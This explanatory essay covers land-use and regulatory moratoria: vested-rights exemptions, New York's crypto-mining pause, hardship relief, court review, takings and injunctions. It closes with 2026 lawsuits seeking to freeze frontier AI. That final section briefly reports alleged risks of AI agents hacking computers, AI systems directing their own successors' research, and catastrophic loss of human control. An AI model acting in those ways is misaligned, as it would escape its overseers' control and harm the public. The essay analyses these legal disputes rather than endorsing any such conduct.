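Most moratoria let some projects go ahead, usually because their owners had already started when the council voted. The council can ruin people who followed the rules if it exempts too few projects, but if it exempts too many, the moratorium may not cover the projects that led to it.

A moratorium must exempt some projects because their owners have a vested right to finish them under the earlier rules. Depending on the state, an owner can acquire this right when they file an application, when the government issues a permit, or when they have spent enough money in reliance on that permit.

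### One drone depot under three rules

Suppose a company wants to build a delivery-drone depot at the edge of a town. In February it spends $300,000 on drawings and a noise study. It files a complete application on March 1, and the town issues a building permit on May 1. By July 1 the company has spent another $2 million and put up the frame. Neighbors complain about the noise, and the town council adopts a moratorium on drone depots.

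| Moratorium starts | Right vests on filing | Right vests with the permit | Right vests after substantial work and spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 15 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| April 1 | Old rules apply | Stopped | Stopped |
| May 2 | Old rules apply | Can build | Stopped |
| July 2 | Old rules apply | Can build | Can build |

Washington uses the filing rule, while New York is among the states that require the most from owners. According to the New York Department of State, an owner there must have done substantial construction and spent substantial sums before the moratorium takes effect. The $300,000 spent on drawings would not be enough, since the company had built nothing.

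California courts have also let cities stop projects that already had permits. In a 1925 case that Sills recounts, a city issued a permit for a four-apartment building, then immediately banned such buildings in the area and revoked the permit. The state's supreme court upheld the revocation.

A filing date is easy to prove, but an application costs much less than a building, so a rule based on filing dates protects many people who have little to lose. A rule based on spending tracks the owner's losses more closely, but nobody knows in advance how much spending is "substantial", and the rule rewards companies for rushing to build before the council can meet. Officials may be tempted to delay construction until the moratorium is ready, but New York's courts do not let them stop valid construction to keep an owner from acquiring a vested right.

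### North Carolina's exemptions

The North Carolina General Assembly combined all three rules. Unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety, a moratorium there does not apply to:

- a project with a valid building permit
- a project whose application for a special use permit (permission that depends on meeting conditions for that use) the local government has accepted as complete
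- development in an approved site-specific vesting plan, which fixes the rules for one site
- development on which the owner has already spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on a valid approval
- a subdivision plat, or map of proposed lots, that the local government accepted for review before it called a hearing on the moratorium

Other complete applications get weaker protection. The government can stop processing them during the moratorium, but afterward the applicant may choose between the rules in force when they applied and those in force at the time of the decision. Owens calls this the "permit choice" rule.

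If the town with the drone depot were in North Carolina and adopted its moratorium on April 1, the result would depend on the type of permit. A depot that needed a special use permit could go ahead if the town had accepted its application as complete. A depot that needed only an ordinary approval would have to wait a few months for the moratorium to end, but could then be built under the old noise rules.

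The statute leaves some doubt about the cut-off date. Owens treats the call for a hearing as the cut-off for special use permits as well as plats, although the wording most naturally ties it to plats. The statute also does not define a call for a hearing. Owens thinks it probably occurs when the governing board authorizes staff to advertise the hearing.

### Can a city stop processing applications?

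San Juan Capistrano's 1998 ordinance, which Sills struck down the following year, stopped the formal processing of development applications on certain large vacant lots. Staff could still prepare studies and environmental reports, but could not hold formal meetings or public hearings on them. The developer, Concorde, therefore could not move its housing proposal toward a decision.

Sills held that California's interim ordinance section does not allow this. The section lets a city prohibit "uses", meaning what owners do with their land, such as housing or industry. The steps for handling a subdivision application come from a separate state law, and a city cannot change them through an interim ordinance. Sills also reasoned that the city can still refuse the project at the end, a point that later helped to decide the Huntington Park case.

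A California developer can therefore finish its studies and hearings during a moratorium. The city cannot stop the developer from starting the review, but it can try to block approval with an interim ordinance once approval is imminent. The developer saves time if the new rules permit the project. If they do not, both sides will have wasted money on the review, which was the city's main complaint.

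Courts elsewhere have disagreed on this point. Sills found a 1975 Virginia ruling that supported his view and a 1986 New York ruling that contradicted it, though he noted that the New York court stated its conclusion in one sentence and gave no reasons.

New York towns that stop processing subdivision applications also risk approving them by default, because under state law a subdivision is approved if the planning board does not act within a set time. The Department of State advises towns to write into the moratorium that it overrides this default, and to cite the exact provision.

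San Juan Capistrano's exemptions were also suspicious. The council exempted approved developments, subdivisions of up to 50 homes, housing for older people, most smaller commercial projects, public institutions and farming. Concorde argued that the moratorium therefore covered only its own project and a few parcels that nobody planned to develop. The city denied this, and Sills did not need to decide who was right. A council can turn a general moratorium into a ban on one company by adding enough exemptions, even though each one looks reasonable on its own.

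### How exemptions start a race

An exemption for pending applications encourages people to file before the pause begins, even if their plans are far from ready, while an exemption for construction already under way encourages them to break ground early. Either exemption therefore encourages the kind of rush that a moratorium is supposed to prevent.

Three New York measures on energy-hungry computing differ in which projects they exempt. The state's 2022 law on cryptocurrency mining, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the environmental conservation law* (2021), covered only applications filed after it took effect. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) compares two later measures on data centers: a bill that passed on June 4, 2026, and an executive order that Governor Kathy Hochul issued in July, when the bill had not yet become law.

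| Measure | Projects outside the pause | How a company could race |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 mining law | Applications filed before the law took effect | File while the bill is pending |
| 2026 data center bill | Projects that began construction by the effective date, and renewals of existing approvals | Break ground while the bill is pending |
| 2026 executive order | Applications that the state had found complete before the date of the order | Little chance, because the cut-off came with the announcement |

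The simplest defense is a cut-off no later than the announcement, as in the executive order. Durham's code does something similar by letting the city stop accepting applications as soon as the council calls a hearing. This is harder for a legislature, which debates in public for months. It could set the cut-off at the date a bill is introduced, but then any member could unsettle an industry by introducing a bill with no chance of passing.

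An early cut-off can also favor projects that have not started over those that have. The order has no exemption for construction already under way, so a company that had begun building a large data center but still needed a state environmental permit might have to stop, while a competitor that had complete paperwork but had not started building could continue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists such unequal treatment among the unsettled legal questions, along with whether developers that have already invested heavily have vested rights.

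Another defense is to protect only complete applications, so that a company cannot secure an exemption by submitting just a name and a sketch. A North Carolina court held in *Ashe County v. Ashe County Planning Board* (2022) that the permit choice rule applies only if the application was complete when the moratorium began. However, officials usually decide whether an application is complete. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Decision of the Regional Director* (2024) describes an application from the Greenidge power plant. The company applied in March 2021, and the department asked for more information three times before declaring the application complete in September. Those requests had a clear purpose, but an agency could use similar ones to delay a project for six months so that a coming moratorium would apply to it. A published checklist would make such a delay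 harder.

Neither defense stops a project that qualifies honestly from growing later. To prevent that, a government has to limit the exemption to the project's existing size. New York's mining law included such a limit, but its filing exemption kept the limit from applying where it would have mattered most.

### New York's pause on cryptocurrency mining

In proof-of-work mining, computers compete to solve puzzles that validate cryptocurrency transactions, and the winners earn coins. The puzzles become harder as more computers join, so the competition uses more electricity. Some companies in New York ran their computers at gas-fired power plants, using the electricity on site instead of sending it to the grid.

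For two years from November 22, 2022, the state could not issue new air permits to fossil-fuel plants that supplied this kind of mining on site. It also could not renew existing permits if that would allow the mining operation to use more electricity. The law did not apply to miners who bought their power from the grid.

At least two plants already in dispute, Greenidge on Seneca Lake and Digihost's plant in North Tonawanda, fell outside the pause because their renewal applications predated it. Greenidge needed a renewal every five years and had applied two months before senators introduced the bill, so it was not rushing to file before the pause.

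Greenidge had reopened a closed coal plant to burn gas, and its 2016 permit was based on the understanding that the plant would supply the grid when demand was high. The company tested cryptocurrency mining there in 2019 and expanded it in 2020. By the state's figures, the plant's greenhouse gas emissions, including those from producing and transporting its fuel, averaged about 166,000 tons a year from 2017 to 2019 and reached 514,000 tons in 2021. The company projected 1.05 million tons a year under the new permit, more than six times the 2017–2019 average.

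Greenidge maintained that this was not an expansion, since it had not asked to raise the emission limits in its permit. The choice of baseline matters because a plant that has used a small part of its allowance can grow several times over without exceeding it. New York's legislature had foreseen this and based the limit on the electricity mining consumed rather than the emissions a permit allowed. The clause would probably have stopped Greenidge's renewal if the company had filed after November 2022.

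The department had already refused the renewal in June 2022 under the state's climate law. Greenidge appealed and kept running, because a New York permit stays in force while a renewal application filed on time is undecided. It also cited the moratorium in its defense, arguing that the state must lack the evidence to refuse a permit because the legislature had ordered a study of mining. Regional Director Dereth Glance rejected this argument in May 2024. She agreed that the moratorium did not apply to Greenidge but found that it supported the refusal, since it showed that legislators were worried about mining's effect on the state's climate goals.

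According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* (2025), a trial court later set the refusal aside but held that the department had the power to refuse permits under the climate law. The two sides settled in November 2025. *Hochul administration approves permit deal for gas-powered cryptocurrency miner* (French and Zhang, 2025) reports that the plant can run for at least five more years but must reduce its actual emissions. Greenidge thus operated throughout the moratorium under a permit that had been due to expire in 2021.

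Digihost's plant expanded its operations during the moratorium. According to Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024), the plant had run at no more than 4% of its annual capacity before Digihost bought it, and it began burning gas around the clock for mining in early 2023. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that campaigned against both plants, calculated from the company's plans that the plant's emissions in one year would be more than twice its total for the previous seven. Anna Kelles, the legislator who drafted the moratorium, urged the governor to refuse Digihost's renewal in 2023 (WAER, 2023), but the moratorium could not stop it. North Tonawanda adopted a two-year local moratorium in July 2024.

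The number of projects the state's pause prevented is hard to estimate, because a company that gave up on a plant would have left no application. The pause expired on November 22, 2024. The department was supposed to finish its study within a year of the law taking effect, but it published only a draft, in May 2025. Reinvent Albany (2025) was still relaying calls to complete it that October. Three months after the pause ended, legislators introduced a bill to extend it until a year after the study, but the bill died in committee (BillTrack50, *NY A05353*, 2025).

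Greenidge has since changed its name to Vulcan and wants to turn the site into a data center. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that the company has asked the grid operator for 200 megawatts in addition to its plant's 107-megawatt capacity. The executive order on data centers covers expansions as well as new construction, but the department would not say whether it covers Vulcan, only that the department had received no new application for the change of use. An exemption for an existing project should therefore specify the project's use as well as its size, or the owner may try to use the exemption for a different business.

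### Hardship exemptions

A hardship exemption is based on the harm to the owner rather than on a date. Officials can let a project go ahead if the moratorium harms its owner much more than others, even if the owner started too late to have a vested right. New York's Department of State advises every local government to include some form of relief in its moratorium.

In New York an owner asks for a variance, which is permission to depart from a zoning rule. The application normally goes to the town's zoning board of appeals, and the owner has to meet the same tests as for a variance from permanent zoning. For a use that the zoning forbids, state law requires the owner to prove four things:

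1. The owner cannot earn a reasonable return from the property, as shown by financial evidence.
2. The hardship is unusual and does not affect much of the neighborhood.
3. The project would not change the neighborhood's essential character.
4. The owner did not create the hardship.

Town boards often prefer to decide exemption requests themselves, but they may do so only if the moratorium expressly replaces the part of state law that assigns those requests to the zoning board. In *Montgomery Group v. Town of Montgomery* (2004), an appeals court held that a planned adult community should receive a variance because the developer faced extraordinary hardship and the project would neither harm public health and safety nor substantially undermine the town's planning.

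The municipal code of Chula Vista, a city in southern California, lets property owners ask the city council for relief from a moratorium. The owner must allege in writing that the moratorium causes a hardship so severe that it amounts to a "taking", a loss for which the Constitution would require compensation. The council must hold a public hearing within three weeks, at which the owner sets out every reason for relief. The council can grant relief, grant it with conditions or refuse it.

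The deadline is valuable because a 90-day moratorium could otherwise end before anyone considered the request. But Chula Vista gives the council no test to apply beyond the owner's claim of a taking, and the councillors who voted for the moratorium also decide the request. New York's zoning boards are a little more detached and have clearer standards, though an owner can take months to assemble the financial proof.

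In both places, a temporary pause makes hardship difficult to prove. The drone company might lose $40,000 a month to interest if the town stopped it on April 1, but it would still own land that it could use or sell after the pause. Every developer in the same position also pays interest, so the company would probably not meet New York's requirement that the hardship be unusual. An owner whose only financing expires during the pause would have a better case, if the owner could not have extended it.

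### The pause on gain-of-function research

When the US government paused some research on viruses, its exception depended on the public's need for a project rather than the burden on the people running it.

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities. Some virologists use them to make viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, partly to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. It asked scientists already receiving federal money for such work to stop voluntarily.

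The pause had no general exemption for existing projects, but the head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. NIH, the main funder, halted 21 projects and later allowed 10 of them to continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS virus does not readily infect ordinary mice, so researchers wanted to adapt it to mice in order to test drugs and vaccines. The pause covered this work because the adaptation makes the virus more dangerous to mice, even though the purpose was to protect people.

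An exception rate of almost half could mean that the pause covered too much at first or that exceptions were too easy to get, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. NIH also had a conflict of interest because it was judging research it had chosen to fund. Chula Vista's council has the opposite bias because it judges objections to its own moratorium.

The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a policy for such research. An advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. NIH lifted the pause that December, after 38 months, when its parent department introduced a review of the most dangerous proposals. Some projects could then be funded, but only after experts had weighed the risks and benefits of each. The pause never applied to privately funded work.

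### How broad should exemptions be?

The main argument for broad exemptions is that people need to be able to rely on the rules. The drone company that has put up a frame by July followed every instruction the town gave it, and it has far more to lose than a company with only an idea. If a permit can suddenly become worthless, lenders will charge more for every project, including those the town wants. Broad exemptions also make a moratorium easier to pass and defend, since the people who would otherwise have the strongest grievances have no reason to sue.

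Reliance is a weaker argument when a permit was always due to expire. Greenidge's 2016 permit ran for five years, and under its terms the state could modify or revoke it if the law materially changed. The company could reasonably expect to operate until September 2021, but it had a much weaker claim to several more years at much higher emissions and for a different purpose.

The main argument against broad exemptions is that they can protect the activity that caused the concern. People around Seneca Lake and in North Tonawanda were worried about plants that were already there, and the state's moratorium did almost nothing to help them. It may have helped the two plants by keeping new gas-powered competitors out for two years.

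The risk of exempting existing projects depends on the kind of harm. If each project adds a little to a total, as with traffic or emissions, a town can exempt existing projects and still prevent most of the increase, as long as those projects don't expand. If a single project could cause a disaster, exempting existing ones leaves much of the danger in place. This is a good reason to judge virus experiments individually, as the government did, instead of exempting every laboratory that had already begun them.

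A government can also attach conditions to an exemption. New York could have let its existing miners continue at their 2022 level on condition that they reported their electricity use. Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025) explains that the state's draft study found public information on only 11 mining operations, none of which had to report its electricity demand. The department had to assume that all of them used proof-of-work and ran at full capacity. The exempt plants had the figures the study needed, but the state had protected them for two years without attaching any conditions.

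## Court review and compensation

An owner who has no exemption can still ask a court to lift a pause or order the government to pay compensation for it. By the time a judge hears the case, the pause has usually been in force for weeks. Some laws instead require officials to persuade a judge before they can stop anything.

### Who goes to court first

A US workplace inspector who finds a trench about to collapse cannot order the workers out. As Perez explains, the inspector can only warn the employer and the workers, and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. If the court issues one without notice to the employer, it expires within five days. By contrast, a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out of the area at once. An operator who objects must challenge the order before a review commission, and neither the commission nor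 a court can suspend it in the meantime.

| Stop | Who decides first | Who has to start a case |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace danger | A federal judge | The Secretary of Labor |
| Mine danger | The inspector | The mine operator |
| Air pollution emergency | A judge, or the EPA for up to 60 days if it cannot practicably sue first | The EPA |
| Aircraft grounding | The FAA | The airline or manufacturer |
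| Local moratorium | The council | The landowner or developer |

Going to court first leaves people in danger while the lawyers prepare. In June 1974, a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio fell to his death through a mesh screen 20 feet above the floor. Twelve days later, two colleagues refused to step onto the screen, and the company sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a Labor Department rule that protects workers who refuse a deadly task when there is no time to get an official to act. The rule reduces the risk from delay only because workers can step away from the danger, and a family living beside a leaking gas tank has no equivalent right.

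Issuing an order before court review is quicker, but a mistaken order does damage until someone overturns it. The company has to pay for the lawsuit, and it seldom recovers its lost profits even if it wins. When the law requires court review first, courts screen out weak cases before they cost anyone money. Perez adds that courts depend on a claimant coming forward, and that both courts and agencies are poorly equipped for a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act.

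A local moratorium takes effect before any judge reviews it, even though traffic and overloaded sewers seldom require action within hours. This is because a public court case would set off a rush to file applications, just as a public hearing would.

### How closely judges look at a pause

Courts usually presume that a council's ordinance is valid and leave the challenger to prove otherwise. Under the most lenient version of this test, a judge upholds an economic regulation if the legislature could have had any rational reason for it. According to the ABA chapter, courts generally uphold moratoria that have a valid public purpose. They strike down those adopted in bad faith or poorly designed for their purpose, and they may find a pause unreasonably long if the municipality is not really doing the planning. Owens cites a 1984 case in which a federal appeals court upheld a ten-and-a-half-month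 pause on permits for fast-food restaurants in one New Orleans neighborhood while the city studied the area.

North Carolina law makes it easier to challenge a moratorium in court. Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a court to block it, and trial and appeal courts must give the case priority. The local government, not the challenger, must prove that it followed the required procedure.

Suppose the town that paused buried hydrogen stores were in North Carolina and published only one of the two notices required for a five-month pause. The company would only have to raise the point, and the town would then have to prove that it had given both. If the company instead disputed the leak rate in the town's findings, it would need its own evidence, and the judge would probably defer to the council. Shifting the burden of proof therefore helps challengers much more when a council skips a required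 step than when it gets the facts wrong.

The clause is also oddly worded because it refers to the procedural requirements "of this subsection", but that subsection contains no other requirements for a local government to meet. Owens reads it as covering the statute's requirements for adopting a moratorium, which is the only reading that gives the clause any effect. The statute sets no deadline for a ruling and leaves the moratorium in force unless a judge blocks it.

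Federal agencies face closer review than legislatures do. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can set aside an "arbitrary" or "capricious" decision, so in practice an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. Congress does not have to explain itself. A company therefore has a better chance of overturning an agency's pause than the same pause in a statute.

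### The deepwater drilling pause of 2010

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an oil leak that lasted until mid-July. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar stopped new drilling in more than 500 feet of water for six months. The order also halted work on 33 wells that companies were already drilling.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the rigs, sued with other companies on June 7. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the pause 15 days later in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" (quoted in Perez). He objected that the department had treated every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed, before anyone knew why it had failed. The department had also not explained why it chose 500 feet. Its report to the president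 implied that outside engineers had endorsed the pause, but they had reviewed only the report's safety recommendations, and several of them publicly opposed a general halt.

Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new order. The government also asked the appeals court to suspend Feldman's injunction. The court refused, partly because the government had not shown that anyone was likely to resume drilling. Few companies would restart an expensive well if the next order might stop it within weeks.

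On July 12, the department withdrew the first pause and imposed another, to last until November 30. The new order defined the affected rigs by their equipment rather than by water depth, but it stopped mostly the same rigs. The department also explained this order much more fully, arguing in part that the ships and crews that respond to spills were already busy with the current one. It lifted the second pause on October 12, about seven weeks early, but did not approve a comparable new well until the end of February 2011.

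Feldman treated the second pause as defiance of his injunction. He held the department in contempt and ordered it to pay the companies more than $500,000 in legal fees. In 2013, a divided panel of the federal appeals court reversed the contempt ruling. The department had stopped enforcing the May order, as the injunction required, and the injunction did not prohibit it from issuing another.

The companies won a quick ruling, but it hardly changed what happened in the Gulf. It did lead the department to give better reasons, which answered part of Feldman's objection. The response ships would have been busy if a second spill had occurred at any rig, so the department no longer had to assume that all the rigs were equally likely to fail. Feldman's demand for a judgment about individual rigs made more sense against the first order, because the rigs had different owners, equipment and safety records.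 By contrast, the FAA could ground every Boeing 737 MAX before it knew the cause of the crashes because the aircraft shared a design.

The appeals court's narrow reading is sound in principle. An agency that loses because it explained its decision badly should be able to try again; otherwise, a drafting mistake could force it to tolerate a real danger. But the reading also gives a determined agency an easy way around an injunction. California's rule against readopting an expired zoning pause prevents a similar workaround. Perez notes that scholars disagree about whether to fix the problem in the agencies' own procedures or in the standard that judges apply.

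Estimates of the jobs lost to the pause vary widely. Perez cites a 2018 article by Amanda Hale, which estimates that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. A federal interagency report of September 2010 estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. The effect of the pause is hard to isolate because the spill also closed fisheries and kept tourists away. Some rigs left the Gulf, and a later ruling could not reverse their departure.

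### When the government has to pay

The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even though the owner keeps the property, if it restricts its use severely enough. Landowners have often argued that a moratorium is a taking because it temporarily prevents them from building anything.

The best precedent for landowners seeking compensation came from a dispute over a church camp. The First English Evangelical Lutheran Church owned 21 acres in a canyon near Los Angeles, where it ran a retreat and a recreation area for disabled children. A forest fire stripped the hills above the canyon in 1977, and a flood destroyed the camp's buildings the following February. In January 1979, Los Angeles County adopted an interim ordinance that prohibited building in the flood area, so the church could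 not rebuild.

In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that if a regulation takes all use of a property, the government must pay for the period in which it did so, even if it later repeals the regulation. California's courts had not allowed owners to recover money for the time before a court struck down a regulation, and the Court found this unconstitutional. Its ruling did not cover the normal delays of obtaining permits and changing zoning. The Court also assumed, without deciding, that the county's ordinance was a taking. In 1989, a California appeals court ruled that it was not, because the ordinance protected lives and was a reasonable temporary measure, so the church received no compensation.

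The Lake Tahoe owners built on that decision, arguing that if a permanent ban on all building is a taking, a temporary ban must be a taking for as long as it lasts. The trial court agreed, but an appeals court reversed it, and in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled against the owners 6 to 3. Justice Stevens refused to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property, because an owner holds land indefinitely and most of its value returns when the pause ends.

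A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose a lot is worth $100,000, earns nothing during the pause and is worth the same afterward, after inflation. If investors expect a return of 5% a year, a delay of *T* years costs the owner this share of the lot's value:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.05^*T*

A one-year pause reduces a property's value by about 5%, and a 32-month pause reduces it by about 12%. If a court considered only the property's value during those 32 months, the loss would be 100% and the owner would win automatically.

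Courts instead apply the factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it. Judges consider:

- the economic impact on the owner
- how far the regulation interferes with expectations on which the owner based an investment
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it spreads burdens widely or singles out one owner

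These factors have no fixed weights, and owners usually lose. The terminal's owner lost partly because it could still run the station at a profit. In the Tahoe case, the trial court found no taking under this test and the owners did not appeal that finding, so the Supreme Court did not apply the factors to their lots.

Stevens also considered requiring payment only after the first year, but he thought this would still put serious financial pressure on planners. He accepted that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but the trial court had found that the agency needed its 32 months, so he would not condemn every longer pause. He left the choice of a general time limit to state legislatures. His remark about skepticism gives a council good reason to explain a long schedule carefully, but it does not make 12 months the dividing line between lawful and unlawful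 pauses.

Owens describes cases with opposite outcomes. North Dakota's supreme court found that a 21-month pause on building permits in a Fargo floodway was not a taking. In 1978, the California city of Rancho Palos Verdes stopped the building of new homes near old landslides, and 30 years later an appeals court held that this was a taking. By the formula above, a 30-year delay costs the owner about 77% of the lot's value, so it is not very different from a permanent ban.

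A moratorium's purpose can matter more to a court than its length. Florida's transportation department wanted 6.5 acres for highway drainage, and the state prohibited development there for five years, with a possible five more. The state's supreme court held in 1990 that this was much the same as deliberately depressing the price before buying the land. A moratorium can also violate rights other than property rights. During a 12-month moratorium, Woodinville, Washington, refused to process a church's application to host a camp for homeless people. The state's supreme court held that the city had violated the church's religious freedom.

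Companies other than landowners have a harder time winning compensation. From 1942 to 1945, the federal government kept nonessential gold mines closed so that miners could move to more useful wartime work. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the owners were due no compensation, since the government had neither occupied the mines nor used them. The Court also said in *Lucas* that people who own goods for sale should expect that new rules could make those goods worthless. An AI developer would probably face both precedents. Its losses could be proportionally larger than a landowner's, because a model that competitors overtake during a six-month pause may never recover its value, while a vacant lot usually does.

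Compensation would give officials a reason to finish on time, but it could also lead to the hasty planning that Stevens feared, and taxpayers would pay whenever a study took longer than forecast. Under current law, owners bear nearly all the cost of an ordinary pause, so the earlier safeguards matter more to them than the chance of a payment.

### Pauses that judges order

A judge can also impose a pause at the request of a party that wants an activity stopped. A preliminary injunction does this while a lawsuit continues. In federal court, the party asking for one must show four things:

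1. It is likely to win the case.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which money cannot put right, before the case ends.
3. The harm it would avoid outweighs the harm to the other side.
4. The injunction is in the public interest.

The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups had objected that Navy sonar exercises off southern California would injure whales, and lower courts had restricted the exercises. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed restrictions. It held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was too low a standard, and it gave great weight to the Navy's need to train its crews.

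A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the other side when even a quick hearing would come too late. The applicant must give sworn facts showing that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order expires by default after 14 days at most. The judge can extend it once for the same length of time for a good reason, or for longer if the other side agrees.

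Federal rules also require the applicant to provide security, usually a bond, in an amount the judge considers proper. If the injunction later proves wrong, the other side can claim its losses against the bond. A council does not have to provide security before it adopts a moratorium. The requirement discourages weak requests for injunctions, but it can also block strong ones from people with little money, so judges sometimes set a token amount for public-interest groups. The other side is then unlikely to recover its losses.

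### The suit to halt frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They asked for two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had when the suit was filed. The second would stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

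*Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that by November 13 no judge had ruled in the nonprofits' suit and no defendant had filed a response. Because the case is in state court, California's rules apply. They are similar to the federal rules, but the judge mainly weighs how likely the plaintiffs are to win at trial and which side would suffer more in the meantime. If the judge issues a temporary restraining order without notice to the defendants, a hearing must follow within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. Private plaintiffs normally have to post a bond.

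The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers harm to a community's health or use of property. A private party can sue under the first law only if it has lost money or property. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the groups claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. This claim has support in a 2023 case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna, in which the state's supreme court accepted a similar diversion of staff time as a sufficient loss.

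Some of the five practices that the complaint challenges are easier to attack than others. Deploying systems that hack other people's computers resembles conduct that the law already forbids, and incidents have been documented. No statute makes it an offense to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. California's courts have also declined to use the Unfair Competition Law to regulate a complicated industry when that task belongs to the legislature, and the companies are likely to rely on those rulings. The plaintiffs therefore have a better chance of winning an order about how companies test and release agents than a general freeze.

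Irreparable harm is the plaintiffs' best argument, but it is difficult to prove. Damages could not repair a catastrophe, and Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* quotes their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, asking the court to act before "devastating and irreversible harm". To show that such harm is likely, the plaintiffs quote the companies' own leaders in their complaint, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. But that estimate covers the whole future of AI, and an interim order would require evidence about the risk in the months before trial and what these five developers will do in that time.

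Better evidence of that kind appears in a motion Florida filed against OpenAI on September 28. It quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. Christiano also thought OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company cannot easily dismiss a warning from a member of its own board, but a judge would still have to decide whether "meaningful" means likely.

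On the other side, a freeze could cost the companies billions of dollars and delay medical and security uses of the new models, while developers outside the case could continue. A limit applied separately to each company would also preserve the leader's advantage, because a company with a weaker model on November 12 could not catch up. The nonprofits could hardly post a bond large enough to cover the companies' losses, and a token bond would leave the companies without compensation if they won. The company executives' support for a slower pace helps the plaintiffs a little, but a company can favor a pause that binds its competitors and still lose heavily from one that does not.

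The proposed freeze would also be hard to enforce. A model can improve at programming and get worse at medical questions, so the freeze would have to define "more capable" before anyone could violate it. Feldman's contempt order failed because he had not explicitly prohibited the second drilling pause. Perez describes a similar dispute between Apple and Epic Games, in which Apple allowed the outside payment links that an injunction required but charged commissions on purchases made through them. In June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating only the "spirit" of an injunction. If courts cannot, a judge who wanted to freeze AI development would need to specify tests and thresholds carefully.

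California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same court a few days after the nonprofits did and sought an injunction under the same law, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. Unlike the nonprofits, the attorney general does not have to show a loss of money or property, and California exempts its officials from posting a bond. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the states want the court to bar self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

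Florida's motion, still pending in mid-November, asks a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing any model without independent safeguards and approval. Attorney General James Uthmeier calls it a rare request that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed" (Engadget, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, 2026). Three days before the filing, OpenAI had announced that training of its most capable models was on hold. This weakens the case for urgency, although the company could resume whenever it judged its own safeguards sufficient. The Florida law behind the motion provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state", so one probably could not control training elsewhere.

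A city council that stops construction can write the rules that let it resume, but a judge has no staff to draft AI standards and no duty to do so. The Florida and San Francisco requests differ most in how a pause would end. Phil Aroneanu, who founded the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants a freeze until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future", as quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. A judge could not easily tell when that had happened. Under Florida's proposal, OpenAI could resume once an independent reviewer approved a model, but someone would first have to choose the reviewer and decide what it should test.

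## Local moratoria on data centers in 2025 and 2026

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Many of the largest new ones serve AI companies, and they use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. Since 2025, local governments in Georgia, North Carolina, Maryland, Kentucky and California have paused data center construction. These pauses test the safeguards in a setting where counties have planners who can write the needed zoning rules.

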